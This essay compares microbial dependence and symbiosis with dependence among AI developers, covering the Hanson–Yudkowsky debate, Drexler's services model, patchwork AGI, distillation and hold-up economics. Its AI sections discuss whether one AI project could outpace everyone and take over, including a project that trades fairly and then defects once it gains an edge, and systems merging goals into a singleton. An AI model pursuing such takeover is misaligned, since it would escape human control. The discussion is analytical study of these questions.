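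Sørensen and colleagues show tagged protein sequences that, judging by their labels, come from this same strain. Suzuki and colleagues collected the strain's RNA after it had lost UCYN-A, so the alga was apparently still expressing genes for proteins destined for UCYN-A.

UCYN-A probably cannot reproduce outside the alga, but the alga can reproduce without UCYN-A, at least in the laboratory. The dependence is therefore unequal by West and colleagues' first condition. In the open ocean, where usable nitrogen is scarce, an alga that lost UCYN-A might not survive for long.

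Biologists still disagree about whether to call the nitroplast an organelle. Karnkowska and colleagues accept it as a true organelle, while *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* describes it as "organelle-like" and notes the absence of transferred genes. The evidence also comes from only one of up to eight proposed lineages of UCYN-A, according to *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A and their algal hosts*. Suzuki and colleagues, who studied the same lineage, had suggested that its partnership was looser than that of another lineage in the open ocean.

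### Dependence without fusion, and fusion without much dependence

Partners can remain dependent on each other without fusing into one organism. Selection acts on how many descendants each partner leaves, and if a partner can find another supplier, its descendants' fate need not be tied to the first. Even a bacterium that has long lived inside its host can be replaced. *Nardonella* had lived in weevils for tens of millions of years when, about 20 million years ago, another bacterium replaced it in the ancestors of today's cereal weevils. Karnkowska and colleagues describe a similar pattern in *Euplotes*, a genus of ciliates whose bacteria are presumably essential to them. The ciliates acquire these bacteria mainly from outside, and one kind frequently replaces another.

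Partners that do share their descendants' fate sometimes depend on each other surprisingly little at the level of proteins. Sørensen and colleagues review four single-celled hosts that pass bacteria, or what used to be bacteria, on to their daughter cells:

| Host | Age of partnership (million years) | Partner's genome (million DNA letters) | Host proteins found in or on partner |
|---|---|---|---|
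| *Epithemia* diatoms | 12–35 | 2.5–3.0 | 6 |
| *Angomonas*, an insect gut parasite | 40–120 | 0.8 | 7 |
| *Braarudosphaera* | About 91 | 1.4 | More than 350 |
| *Paulinella*, an amoeba | 90–140 | About 1 | Hundreds |

All four hosts control how many partners they contain or coordinate their division, but only two supply their partners with many proteins. This suggests that reliable inheritance usually comes before deep genetic dependence. Age alone does not explain the difference, and neither does genome size, since the partner with the smallest genome receives only a few host proteins. The counts of imported proteins are also incomplete. The *Epithemia* study detected only 6.5 per cent of the diatom's predicted proteins, so it could have missed many imports.

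The bacterial partners of *Epithemia* diatoms, which also fix nitrogen, have lost photosynthesis but little else that they need to reproduce. Elhai (2026), in *Genomes of N2-fixing endosymbionts of unicellular eukaryotes and host-independence*, compared six genomes of bacteria from these diatoms and their close relatives. The bacteria retained all but three of 27 DNA repair proteins, for example, and some appeared to need only a carbon source from the host. Yet the diatoms pass them on through both sexual and asexual reproduction. *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) uses *Epithemia* to question whether two cells need gene transfer and protein import to become stably integrated. If they do not, the dispute over the word "organelle" is partly separate from the question of fusion, which depends on whether the partners reproduce and undergo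 selection together.

Inheritance does not guarantee that a partnership will last, either. Elhai counts three long-lasting acquisitions of cyanobacteria in 1.6 billion years, which produced the chloroplast, the photosynthetic organelle of *Paulinella* and the nitroplast. But at least four more such partnerships seem to have begun relatively recently. Either the present is unusual, or these partnerships form often and rarely last. If four began every 35 million years, a rate guessed from the age of the *Epithemia* partnership, about 180 would have formed over the 1.6 billion years. Three old ones are known to survive.

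That estimate is very rough, because biologists have surely missed some partnerships of every age. The path from dependence to fusion is also hard to reconstruct, because nobody can examine the partnerships that failed. A trait common to the survivors, such as inheritance, could have caused the fusion, helped it last or developed afterwards. West and colleagues call many of their ideas tentative, and note that biologists understand transitions between species much less well than those within a species.

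## Whether specialised AI systems would come to depend on one another

A microbe becomes dependent when it loses an ability that its neighbours supply. AI systems could become dependent in a similar way if developers found it cheaper to build narrow systems and buy everything else from other developers. Since at least 1999, people have disagreed about whether this would happen, usually as part of a larger argument about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, which would be harder for a project that needed the others.

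### The case against self-sufficiency

In *Dreams of Autarky* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson argued that futurists expect too much self-sufficiency, or autarky, from future technology. He suspects they do so because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. Modern wealth comes instead from a worldwide division of labour. Factories use parts and materials from distant places, and the gains from letting each place specialise far outweigh the cost of shipping. Specialists who work near one another also get better at improving their specialty. A group that made everything itself would therefore give up cheap inputs and fall behind on improvements.

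A breakthrough in one technology does not remove this dependence. Hanson imagined a nanotechnology factory that could turn simple chemicals into almost any product, including another factory. At the time, manufacturing took about 15 per cent of GDP, and the physical equipment for it took about 5 per cent. Precise control over atoms would directly lower only the cost of the equipment. The owner would still have to automate quality control, waste management and error recovery, which Hanson thought would take far more advanced AI than anyone had.

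Hanson applied the same reasoning to software. Small programs are cheap to run and copy but expensive to adapt, because they only work in the context their makers had in mind. People cost more but adapt easily because they have common sense, so it had usually been cheaper to combine the two than to build a program with common sense. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program that could pass for a human in conversation.

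That prediction has not held up well, since one general language model can now hold such a conversation and do many other things. But the companies that build these models still depend on suppliers for chips and electricity, and they train their models on text that other people wrote.

Hanson argued that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but that small connected groups are too, and remain far ahead. He did not claim that autarky is impossible. By this standard, a self-sufficient AI system would have to do everything about as well as a rival that buys from specialists. Similarly, a bacterium that makes all its own amino acids can lose to one that gets them from the medium.

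### Does dependence stop a runaway leader?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an exchange, mostly from late 2008, about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought it could, and Hanson doubted it.

Hanson listed interdependence among the factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. When firms need inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain along with it, which narrows the gap. Leaked information also narrows the gap because others copy the leader, and competitors may all survive if each can adapt to a different niche. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

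Yudkowsky accepted these factors but gave more weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. An ordinary software company buys chips from a manufacturer such as Intel and electricity from a utility, so its success depends on theirs and it cannot improve the chips or electricity itself. The more of its supply chain a project takes over, the more its improvements can speed up further improvements. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because the computer industry relies on chip factories. Someone with an advanced nanofactory and a library of designs might be able to, because the nanofactory could make more nanofactories.

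Suppose a project does 90 per cent of its work itself, measured by cost, and buys the other 10 per cent at a fixed price. However efficient its own part becomes, its total costs can fall at most tenfold. If it buys just 1 per cent, they can fall up to a hundredfold. Dependence on outsiders therefore limits how far a project can get ahead by improving itself, as Hanson wanted to show. But it also gives the project a growing reason to stop buying from them, because purchases make up a larger share of its costs as its own work gets cheaper.

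Hanson thought that groups in different places could each automate one stage of a project's production and ship their output to one another. Yudkowsky replied that although sending information costs almost nothing, a typical computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors. He added that this "proves nothing", and computing has since become more like what Hanson described. AI models now run mostly on specialised chips in large data centres, and most of their users are somewhere else. Those users do depend on others for computing, but on a fairly small number of companies.

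They also disagreed about whether trade would last. Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can take over, even if competitors share nothing.
- Progress is steep enough that a leader will dominate if competitors keep their discoveries to themselves, but not if they share them.
- Progress includes sudden jumps, so that a project can trade fairly for years, make one more discovery and then have the option of taking over.

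He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second group and AI to the third. In the third case, a project could also leave the trading arrangement, keep following what others published and accumulate private advantages. Such a project would resemble a microbe that keeps absorbing its neighbours' leaked products after it stops leaking anything useful.

Hanson replied that expecting others to treat any new technology as a winner-take-all contest is enough to make it look like one. Firms that seek ordinary profits let themselves become interdependent because they expect other firms to do the same. If he is right, dependence between AI developers rests partly on trust, and a developer that feared a race would try to do more for itself even where buying was cheaper. Microbes have no equivalent, because a cell cannot keep a gene in anticipation of a rival's behaviour.

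### Can AI systems trade what they know?

Two systems can depend on each other's knowledge only if each can use what the other has learned, which Yudkowsky considered unlikely. He argued that if two AI systems see an apple and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if both run the same code. Different designs would make sharing even harder. He noted that AI programmers in 2008 did not buy ready-made knowledge for their programs because they found it easier to start from raw examples and let each program learn for itself. Cheaper computing would make that easier still.

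Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that AI systems would be narrow specialists. A person's skill in a field such as biology research draws on many general abilities, such as forming hypotheses and planning over long periods. He compared an AI with human-like skill in only one such field to a global economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Chess was an exception, because a computer can win using specialised methods that have little to do with how people play.

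Hanson expected the barriers to trade to fall. He wrote that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then converge on a few standards. Academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers would have customers to satisfy. He also thought an AI would need an enormous amount of accumulated content, so a community that shared its content would beat anyone who started from scratch. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

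Hanson and Yudkowsky came to see much of their disagreement as being about where AI progress comes from. If it comes from a few deep design insights, one project might find them first and leave the others behind, but a whole industry would advance together if progress comes from accumulating content. Hanson calculated that 20 insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together multiply it by about a million. He thought even this would be nowhere near enough for a takeover, and he saw no sign that AI research produced such insights at that rate.

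Language models support parts of both positions. Developers got broad ability by applying a general learning method to huge amounts of text, most of which nobody had organised for the purpose. Hanson had ruled out something close to this. But he had also told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", as language models do by learning from text that people wrote.

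Yudkowsky was largely right about toasters, since a model that writes good computer code can usually also translate, summarise and answer questions about medicine. But he was wrong about trade, at least for current systems, because models with quite different designs can exchange ordinary text, and many developers start by downloading someone else's trained model.

AI systems can trade easily, but they have less need to than Hanson expected. A bacterium that lacks tryptophan cannot use histidine instead. A general model, however, can do a fair amount of legal work without specialising in contract law, so a legal specialist has to be noticeably better or cheaper to be worth paying for.

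### General ability from specialised services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most detailed case for lasting specialisation. Drexler suggested thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than a single mind with goals of its own. Each service performs some task, and other services coordinate them. A collection that covers every task, including developing new services, is as general as any single agent could be. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services" and saw little that a unified general agent could add.

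Critics had objected that building so many separate systems would be expensive. Drexler replied that developers in practice start with parts and combine them, whereas the objection assumes they must divide up a complete, unified intelligence. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would contain components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people mean. He expected developers to build larger systems in the same way, up to systems that helped people design and manage space transport.

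The models that followed Drexler's report weaken this argument. Separate systems might have provided translation, summarising and programming, but a single language model now provides all three. Developers still make specialised models, often by adapting a general model to a particular job and shrinking it, because a smaller model costs less to run. But a company that owns the general model can make as many of these specialists as it likes without another company's help.

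Another of Drexler's own arguments points towards concentration. He noted that self-driving cars, unlike people, learn collectively. The manufacturer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains an improved system centrally and sends it to every car. With N cars, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost is 1/N.

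Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million hours of driving, and each car drives 500 hours a year. A single car would meet it once in 2,000 years on average. A fleet of 100,000 cars would meet it about 50 times a year, so the manufacturer could correct the problem for all of them within weeks. A rival with 1,000 cars would meet it only once every two years. Drexler's world of services may therefore contain a huge variety of systems but few independent developers.

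Two AI systems with the same owner can depend on each other completely without protecting any competitor, because they are more like two organs of one body than two species.

### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They call this a patchwork AGI. An agent here is an AI system that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code, as well as answer questions.

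Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A coordinates the work. B searches for market news and company filings, C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and D runs code to look for trends. A then combines the results. The group can produce the report although none of the four could do so alone.

In the example, B can search and D can run code because someone gave B a search tool and D a programming tool. One capable model with all the tools might produce the report by itself. If so, the agents' dependence would come from how the designer divided the tools and would last only as long as the tools stayed divided.

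Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect specialists. Using the most powerful model for every task is too expensive, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the most powerful models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Developers would then work on routers, programs that send each task to the most suitable agent. Scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and guides it through a task, also encourages specialisation, because scaffolding that helps in one field may hinder the model in others.

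Another reason was that individual models had uneven abilities. They could reason at the level of a PhD student on some hard problems and make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Most could not reliably complete software tasks that would take a person three hours or more. The best models can now complete much longer software tasks. Individual models may still have gaps that a partner could fill, but an argument that relies on those gaps gets weaker as models improve, unlike the argument from price.

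### What it costs to use a specialist

A general system gains from using a cheaper specialist only if the transaction costs less than the specialist saves. If the general system could do a job itself for $10 and a specialist would charge $6, then finding the specialist, explaining the job and checking the result must cost less than $4 in total. Yudkowsky made a similar point about people. In theory, anyone can gain by trading with someone less capable, because each can do what they are relatively best at, but the costs of training and supervising that person and checking their work can exceed the gain.

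Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect these costs to determine how dense the network of agents becomes. If the costs stay high, agents will rarely use one another. Two technical standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, give agents a common way to find and use tools or other agents. The network could grow very quickly if such standards reduce the costs to almost nothing. Tomašev and colleagues think the standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills. The standards also roughly fit the kind of convergence that Hanson predicted in 2008.

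Handoffs between specialists also introduce errors. Suppose the financial report has four steps, and a specialist gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a generalist. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the specialists produce a correct report about 89 per cent of the time and the generalist about 81 per cent. But if the report involves four handoffs, and the specialists misunderstand one another in 3 per cent of handoffs, their success rate falls to about 78 per cent, below the generalist's.

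Yudkowsky doubted that dividing a mind into separate parts makes it better. He observed that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, although a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. A thousand scientists who have together read every paper in a field still have to compare notes in words, whereas a single mind that had read all the papers could connect their contents directly.

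Tomašev and colleagues point out that digital agents have advantages over human teams. They can communicate much faster, a coordinator can deal with every member directly, and they may all be copies of one model, which reduces conflicts over goals. But copies also share the same knowledge and mostly the same weaknesses. Agents that are more alike cooperate more easily but need one another less.

Identical agents can still be useful to one another when a task splits into parts that they can work on at the same time. That is a reason to use many agents, but it doesn't make any one of them hard to replace, because another copy can take over if it fails.

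Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that a group of agents can routinely solve but no member can solve alone. A stricter test of dependence would compare the group with a single agent that has all the group's tools and as much computing power as the whole group. If the single agent does just as well, the members depend on one another only because of how someone set up the group.

### Is keeping an ability costly?

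Hanson, Yudkowsky, Drexler, and Tomašev and colleagues argue mainly from economics, computing and the history of technology. The comparison of AI systems with Black Queen evolution is only an analogy, and how well it fits depends on the same conditions that determine whether a microbe loses a function.

A microbe benefits from losing a gene when expressing it uses scarce resources. Storing an AI model uses almost none, since an unused model is just a file. Running it is expensive, but a developer can avoid most of that expense without giving up the model. Suppose a company has a million tasks a year and a general model that costs 10 cents per task. A specialised model costs 1 cent per task and succeeds on 90 per cent of them, and the company can tell when it has failed. Trying the specialised model on every task costs $10,000, and using the general model for the remaining 100,000 costs another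 $10,000. The company cuts its annual bill from $100,000 to $20,000 and keeps its general model, much as *E. coli* keeps a gene when it reduces the gene's expression instead of losing it.

The larger expense is creating the ability and keeping it up to date. If the company had to spend $1 million a year developing its own general model, it would do much better to buy those 100,000 answers from a supplier, even at 12 cents each, or $12,000 in total. A cell inherits its genes and spends resources mainly on using them, while an AI developer has to pay for an ability before it can use it. Most dependent companies will therefore be ones that never had the ability, rather than ones that gave it up.

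### Does the product leak?

*Alteromonas* protects *Prochlorococcus* from peroxide because it cannot protect itself without also helping its neighbours. The supplier of an AI service, by contrast, can charge for each answer and refuse particular customers, so nobody gets the benefit just by being nearby. Published research and freely downloadable models are closer to leaky functions, since anyone can use them once they are released.

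Payment makes the relationship between supplier and customer more mutual than most relationships between microbes. A microbe that helps others usually gains nothing from them, but a supplier loses income when a customer fails. Hanson had this effect in mind when he listed interdependence among the factors that keep a winner from pulling too far ahead. The amount of protection depends on the customer's size. A supplier with 10,000 similar customers loses 0.01 per cent of its income when one fails, and it may win that back by taking over the customer's business.

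Software also changes how many suppliers a community needs. The formula for the helpers' share of a population, p = (1 − B)/H, gave one fifth when a population of only helpers could supply 4.5 times what the beneficiaries needed (H = 4.5). If one AI developer could serve 1,000 companies, H would be 1,000 and, with the same saving (B = 0.1), the helpers' share would be 0.09 per cent, or about one company in 1,100. Serving more customers would require more chips but not more suppliers.

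The formula fits AI services only loosely because it assumes that helpers are unpaid. When suppliers are scarce, they can raise their prices, which rewards new suppliers. This resembles the advantage that rare helpers have over beneficiaries when help is scarce. But a new supplier must first pay for development, and an existing one may be able to cut its prices until the newcomer gives up. A community of AI systems could therefore depend heavily on a function that only one or two companies perform.

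### Is the ability lost or only unused?

A bacterium that has lost a gene cannot easily get it back, but a company that stops using a model can keep a copy and restart it at any time, such as the day its new supplier raises the price.

The old model may no longer be good enough to compete, though, even if nobody has deleted it. If the best available models halve the cost of a task every year, a copy stored for three years costs eight times as much to use as the current one. The people who knew how to improve it may also have left. Hanson's point about small programs applies too, since a program that depends on its context gets harder to use as that context changes.

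This kind of dependence is still weaker than an auxotroph's. An auxotroph stops growing without its amino acid, whereas a company that loses its AI supplier may be able to carry on with something slower or more expensive. In a competitive market, that disadvantage might eventually ruin the company, but it has time to look for another supplier or build a replacement.

Chips and electricity are different, because an AI system cannot run without them. Yudkowsky noted that building a factory to make chips as good as Intel's would be very expensive for a software company. A company also cannot store such a factory as a file and restart it later. Dependence on hardware and energy is therefore the nearest thing in AI to obligate dependence. Whether it protects anyone from being eliminated depends on who makes the hardware. A chip maker that AI developers cannot do without is in a strong position,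 but the developers may not need one another.

### Learning a supplier's ability through distillation

A customer can also escape dependence by learning to do what its supplier does. One way is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger AI model many questions or tasks, records its answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If this works well, the new model also handles questions it was not trained on, because it has picked up some of the patterns behind the answers. The developer does not need to see the stronger model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

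Distillation is a little like horizontal gene transfer, although downloading a model is a closer parallel because it copies the ability itself. As Drexler observed, machines can copy a learned skill as easily as downloading software, while every person has to learn it anew. Distillation works even when the supplier does not offer a download, because the developer rebuilds the ability from examples of its use. Bacteria cannot rebuild an ability from its products in this way, so an auxotroph that absorbs its neighbour's tryptophan does not gain the ability to make it.

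An AI service is therefore leaky in an unusual way. The supplier can control who gets each answer, but every answer it sells contains some information about how to produce others like it. The customers who buy the most answers also have the most to gain from no longer having to buy them.

Whether a customer distils a supplier's model into its own depends on how much it uses the service. Suppose the supplier charges 2 cents per answer, and a customer spends $10,000 on 500,000 answers and another $20,000 on training. If its own model then produces comparable answers for half a cent each, the customer saves 1.5 cents per answer and recovers its $30,000 after two million answers. That takes about ten weeks for a customer that needs ten million answers a year, but 20 years for one that needs 100,000, so the smaller customer has no reason to try. Distillation would thus free the large customers,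 which are the most likely to become rivals, and leave the small ones dependent.

The calculation assumes that the copy is as good as the original and stays that way. A distilled model may do badly on kinds of task that its developer did not think to include. The supplier also keeps improving its model, so the copy falls behind unless the customer distils it again. If a new version appears every six months, a customer that needs ten million answers a year has about three and a half months to benefit from each copy after recovering its costs. The customer still depends on the supplier for improvements, though no longer for every answer.

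Distillation therefore has two opposite effects on whether many AI developers survive. It weakens dependence, because a customer that can copy an ability has less reason to care whether the supplier survives. But it also makes it harder for the leader to pull away, because the others can keep copying part of what it can do. Hanson listed this second effect under leaks of information, separately from interdependence. A field in which everyone copies the leader might stay competitive even if no developer depended on another, but only while followers had access to the leader's outputs and enough chips to train on them.

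## Whether dependent AI systems would merge

A company that depends on a supplier's AI can end that dependence by switching to another supplier, building its own AI, or merging with the supplier. Since the 1930s, economists have studied why some firms merge with their suppliers while others keep buying from them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, has argued that AI systems would have more reason to merge than companies do, because they could combine their goals as well as their assets.

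### Three things called merging

"Merging" has at least three meanings in discussions of AI:

- Common ownership, when one owner controls systems that used to have different owners.
- Operation as one system, when several models work together so closely that users deal with a single product.
- Adoption of one set of goals, when systems that pursued different aims come to pursue the same ones.

AI systems can come under common ownership, operate as one system, or share an objective, and each can occur without the others. A holding company could own two AI developers whose models never communicate. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its model Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The two companies' work ran as one system, although neither owned the other. Two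 developers could also give their systems the same objective without connecting them or sharing any property.

Engineers also use "merge" to mean averaging the weights of two trained models to combine their skills. This produces one system, but the original models don't negotiate over its goals, and it won't necessarily pursue a compromise between theirs.

Common ownership immediately reduces the number of independent powers, but operating as one system does not necessarily do so, because the owners can separate again. Shared goals could turn many systems into a singleton even if they still had different legal owners. Of the three, shared goals come closest to the negligible conflict that biologists require before they call two partners one organism.

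### Why dependence can lead to integration

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could in principle buy every task separately on the market. He answered that using a market has its own costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. AI could lower the costs of both using markets and managing firms, so Coase's reasoning alone isn't enough to predict whether firms would get larger or smaller.

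Oliver Williamson, writing from the 1970s onwards, added that dependence often begins only after a deal. A buyer may have many suppliers to choose from at first, but switching becomes expensive once it has fitted its business to one of them. No contract covers everything that might happen, so the supplier may be able to reopen the terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued in 1978 that the supplier can then demand up to the difference between what the buyer's investment is worth with this supplier and what it would be worth with the next best one. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

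Suppose a software company can spend $10 million fitting its product to one supplier's AI model. The fitted product creates a surplus of $16 million, but only with that model. Once the company has spent the money, the supplier can threaten to withdraw the model unless it gets half the surplus. The company expects to receive only $8 million, so it doesn't invest. A single owner of both businesses would invest because it would keep the whole $16 million.

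The supplier loses too, because it would have received $8 million if the software company had invested, and now it gets nothing. Both sides therefore have a reason to look for a way to remove the threat, such as a merger.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out in 1986 that a merger also weakens someone's incentives. They defined ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If the software company buys the supplier, it gains that right and the supplier's owners lose it. Suppose those owners could spend $3 million on a separate improvement worth $8 million. If they kept the supplier, they would make the improvement because they would expect to bargain for half its value, or $4 million, but they would not make it as employees with no claim on the result. The merger then gains $6 million from the first investment and loses $5 million from the second, and the remaining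 $1 million may not cover the legal fees.

### Alternatives to a merger

A contract can sometimes solve the problem. If the supplier pays $3 million in advance, the software company receives $11 million in total and makes a profit of $1 million, while the supplier keeps $5 million of its eventual $8 million. This works only if the supplier can check that the company made the investment. A lasting contract for an AI service is also hard to write, because the model may be obsolete within a year and the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as an adequate successor.

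A second supplier helps even if it is a poor substitute. Let v be what the investment would be worth with the next best supplier, in millions of dollars. The first supplier can now bargain over only the remaining 16 − v, so the software company receives:

v + (16 − v)/2 = (16 + v)/2

The investment pays if this exceeds 10, so v must be more than 4. The company would therefore invest without a merger if a substitute preserved more than a quarter of the surplus. A company that can more easily replace its supplier has less reason to merge with it and less reason to care whether it survives.

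Competition law is another obstacle. American law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and other jurisdictions have similar rules, so the largest AI developers could not freely buy one another. Authorities usually worry less when a company buys its supplier, unless the purchase could cut the company's rivals off from that supplier.

Economists also disagree about how often hold-up causes mergers. Klein, Crawford and Alchian's best-known example was General Motors, which bought the rest of its supplier Fisher Body in 1926. They argued that Fisher had exploited a long-term contract to supply car bodies. Coase later examined the historical evidence and concluded that no hold-up had occurred. General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919, which already gave it considerable influence. Economists still disagree about the motive for this purchase a century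 later, so recent AI deals will not settle the question quickly either.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf, which makes software for programmers, relied on Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2025 it announced that Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all its direct capacity for three of them. The announcement, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), is cited here under Cognition, the AI company that later bought Windsurf.

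Windsurf had some capacity from other companies that run Claude on their own servers, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. It cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro within its product by a quarter and recommended the model as a strong alternative. Free users lost direct access to the older Claude models, but they could still use them by buying access from Anthropic and entering their own API key. This was the only way for anyone to use Claude Sonnet 4, the newest model, in Windsurf.

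Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because its rival OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as finding it "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which may have contributed but doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf in particular. The American Bazaar noted that three competing tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch. Anthropic had also released its own coding product, Claude Code, that February.

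Anthropic stopped supplying Windsurf when Windsurf seemed about to join a competitor. This was not hold-up in the economists' sense, because Windsurf was willing to pay and there is no sign that Anthropic asked for more money. A company that secures one supplier through a merger can therefore lose another supplier, a possibility missing from the two-party example.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed some of its technology, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, Windsurf was again relying on its old supplier, Anthropic, and its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing fits Kaplan's explanation, since Windsurf no longer seemed about to join OpenAI, although Anthropic may also have had more computing power by then.

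### Cursor joins SpaceX

Cursor's case comes closer to a merger caused by dependence. In April 2026, SpaceX said it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay it $10 billion to "work together", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). By June it had decided to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The two prices can't be compared directly, because the higher one also covered Cursor's existing business.

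Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. It said the main gain was computing power, since SpaceX has a huge number of the chips that Cursor needs to train models. The two companies had already started training models together and had released one, Grok 4.6, two days earlier. Sharing chips and unreleased models under a contract would have left many decisions open, so hold-up may have been a concern. But SpaceX also wanted to catch up with its rivals in AI, and it might have bought a successful coding company even if a contract would have worked.

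Cursor, like Windsurf, then risked losing another supplier. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other Elon Musk companies had broken contracts. OpenAI later reversed the decision.

The notice would have given Cursor 76 days to adjust, whereas Windsurf had less than a week. OpenAI described 76 days as the maximum its contract provided. A contract can therefore give a dependent company time to find a substitute even when it does not guarantee supply. Cursor also depended less on any one supplier than Windsurf did, because it was already making models such as Composer 2.

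### Microsoft builds its own models

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and built many of its AI products on OpenAI's models, but it reduced this reliance in 2026. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that revised terms left Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI directly. In July Microsoft began using its own MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features, which *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) describes as "chipping away" at its reliance on its partners. *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026) also lists GitHub Copilot among the affected products and gives lower costs as the reason for the change.

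By October, Microsoft's AI chief was telling staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*). A company with such a model has a realistic alternative when it negotiates with OpenAI, even if it never uses the model everywhere.

Microsoft also still depended on OpenAI for revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, described an analysis of Microsoft's filings in August that attributed about 70 per cent of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI. A company can need a partner's money long after it has learned to do without the partner's models. Replacing a model in Excel reduces Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's models but may not affect its dependence on OpenAI for revenue.

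Hold-up theory predicts that a dependent company will want to control what it depends on. It can do this by buying its supplier or by building a replacement in-house, and economists count both as integration. Buying removes an independent company, but building leaves the supplier independent and adds a competitor. Microsoft's choice to build therefore made it less dependent and, at least for now, increased the number of companies with leading models.

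### Models that no supplier can withdraw

Some American companies rely on Chinese AI models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly investigated this. Their chairmen concluded that the models are spreading because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model combines all three.

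The chairmen warn of growing dependence on Chinese open-weight AI models and compare them with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They expect that removing entrenched models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The companies' own evidence suggests that replacing the models would usually be much easier than that. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models whose operating and computing costs reached at least $5,000 each. Prokerala reports that the company estimated it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but thought it could replace the models in most other uses almost immediately. Nobody has tested these estimates by making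 the company switch. They also come from a large technology company, and a smaller business might find switching harder.

Six months would also matter less here than it would have for Windsurf, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it while it prepares a replacement. The developer cannot switch it off. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and uses one of them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. Those exchanges could continue if Alibaba disappeared tomorrow. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing and have no commercial agreements with them, so the developers would lose no income if the two companies stopped using their models.

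Access to future versions is less secure. The chairmen report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If it did restrict access, American users could keep the models they already have, but these would gradually fall behind.

A buyer may also not know which models it depends on. The use of Moonshot's model in Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified it. The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. If regulators banned a model, companies would first have to find it, and finding a hidden model might take longer than replacing it.

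The table classifies what followed in each case:

| Dependent company | What it relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Claude models | Partial replacement, then continued dependence |
| Cursor | Outside models and computing power | Building in-house, then acquisition by SpaceX |
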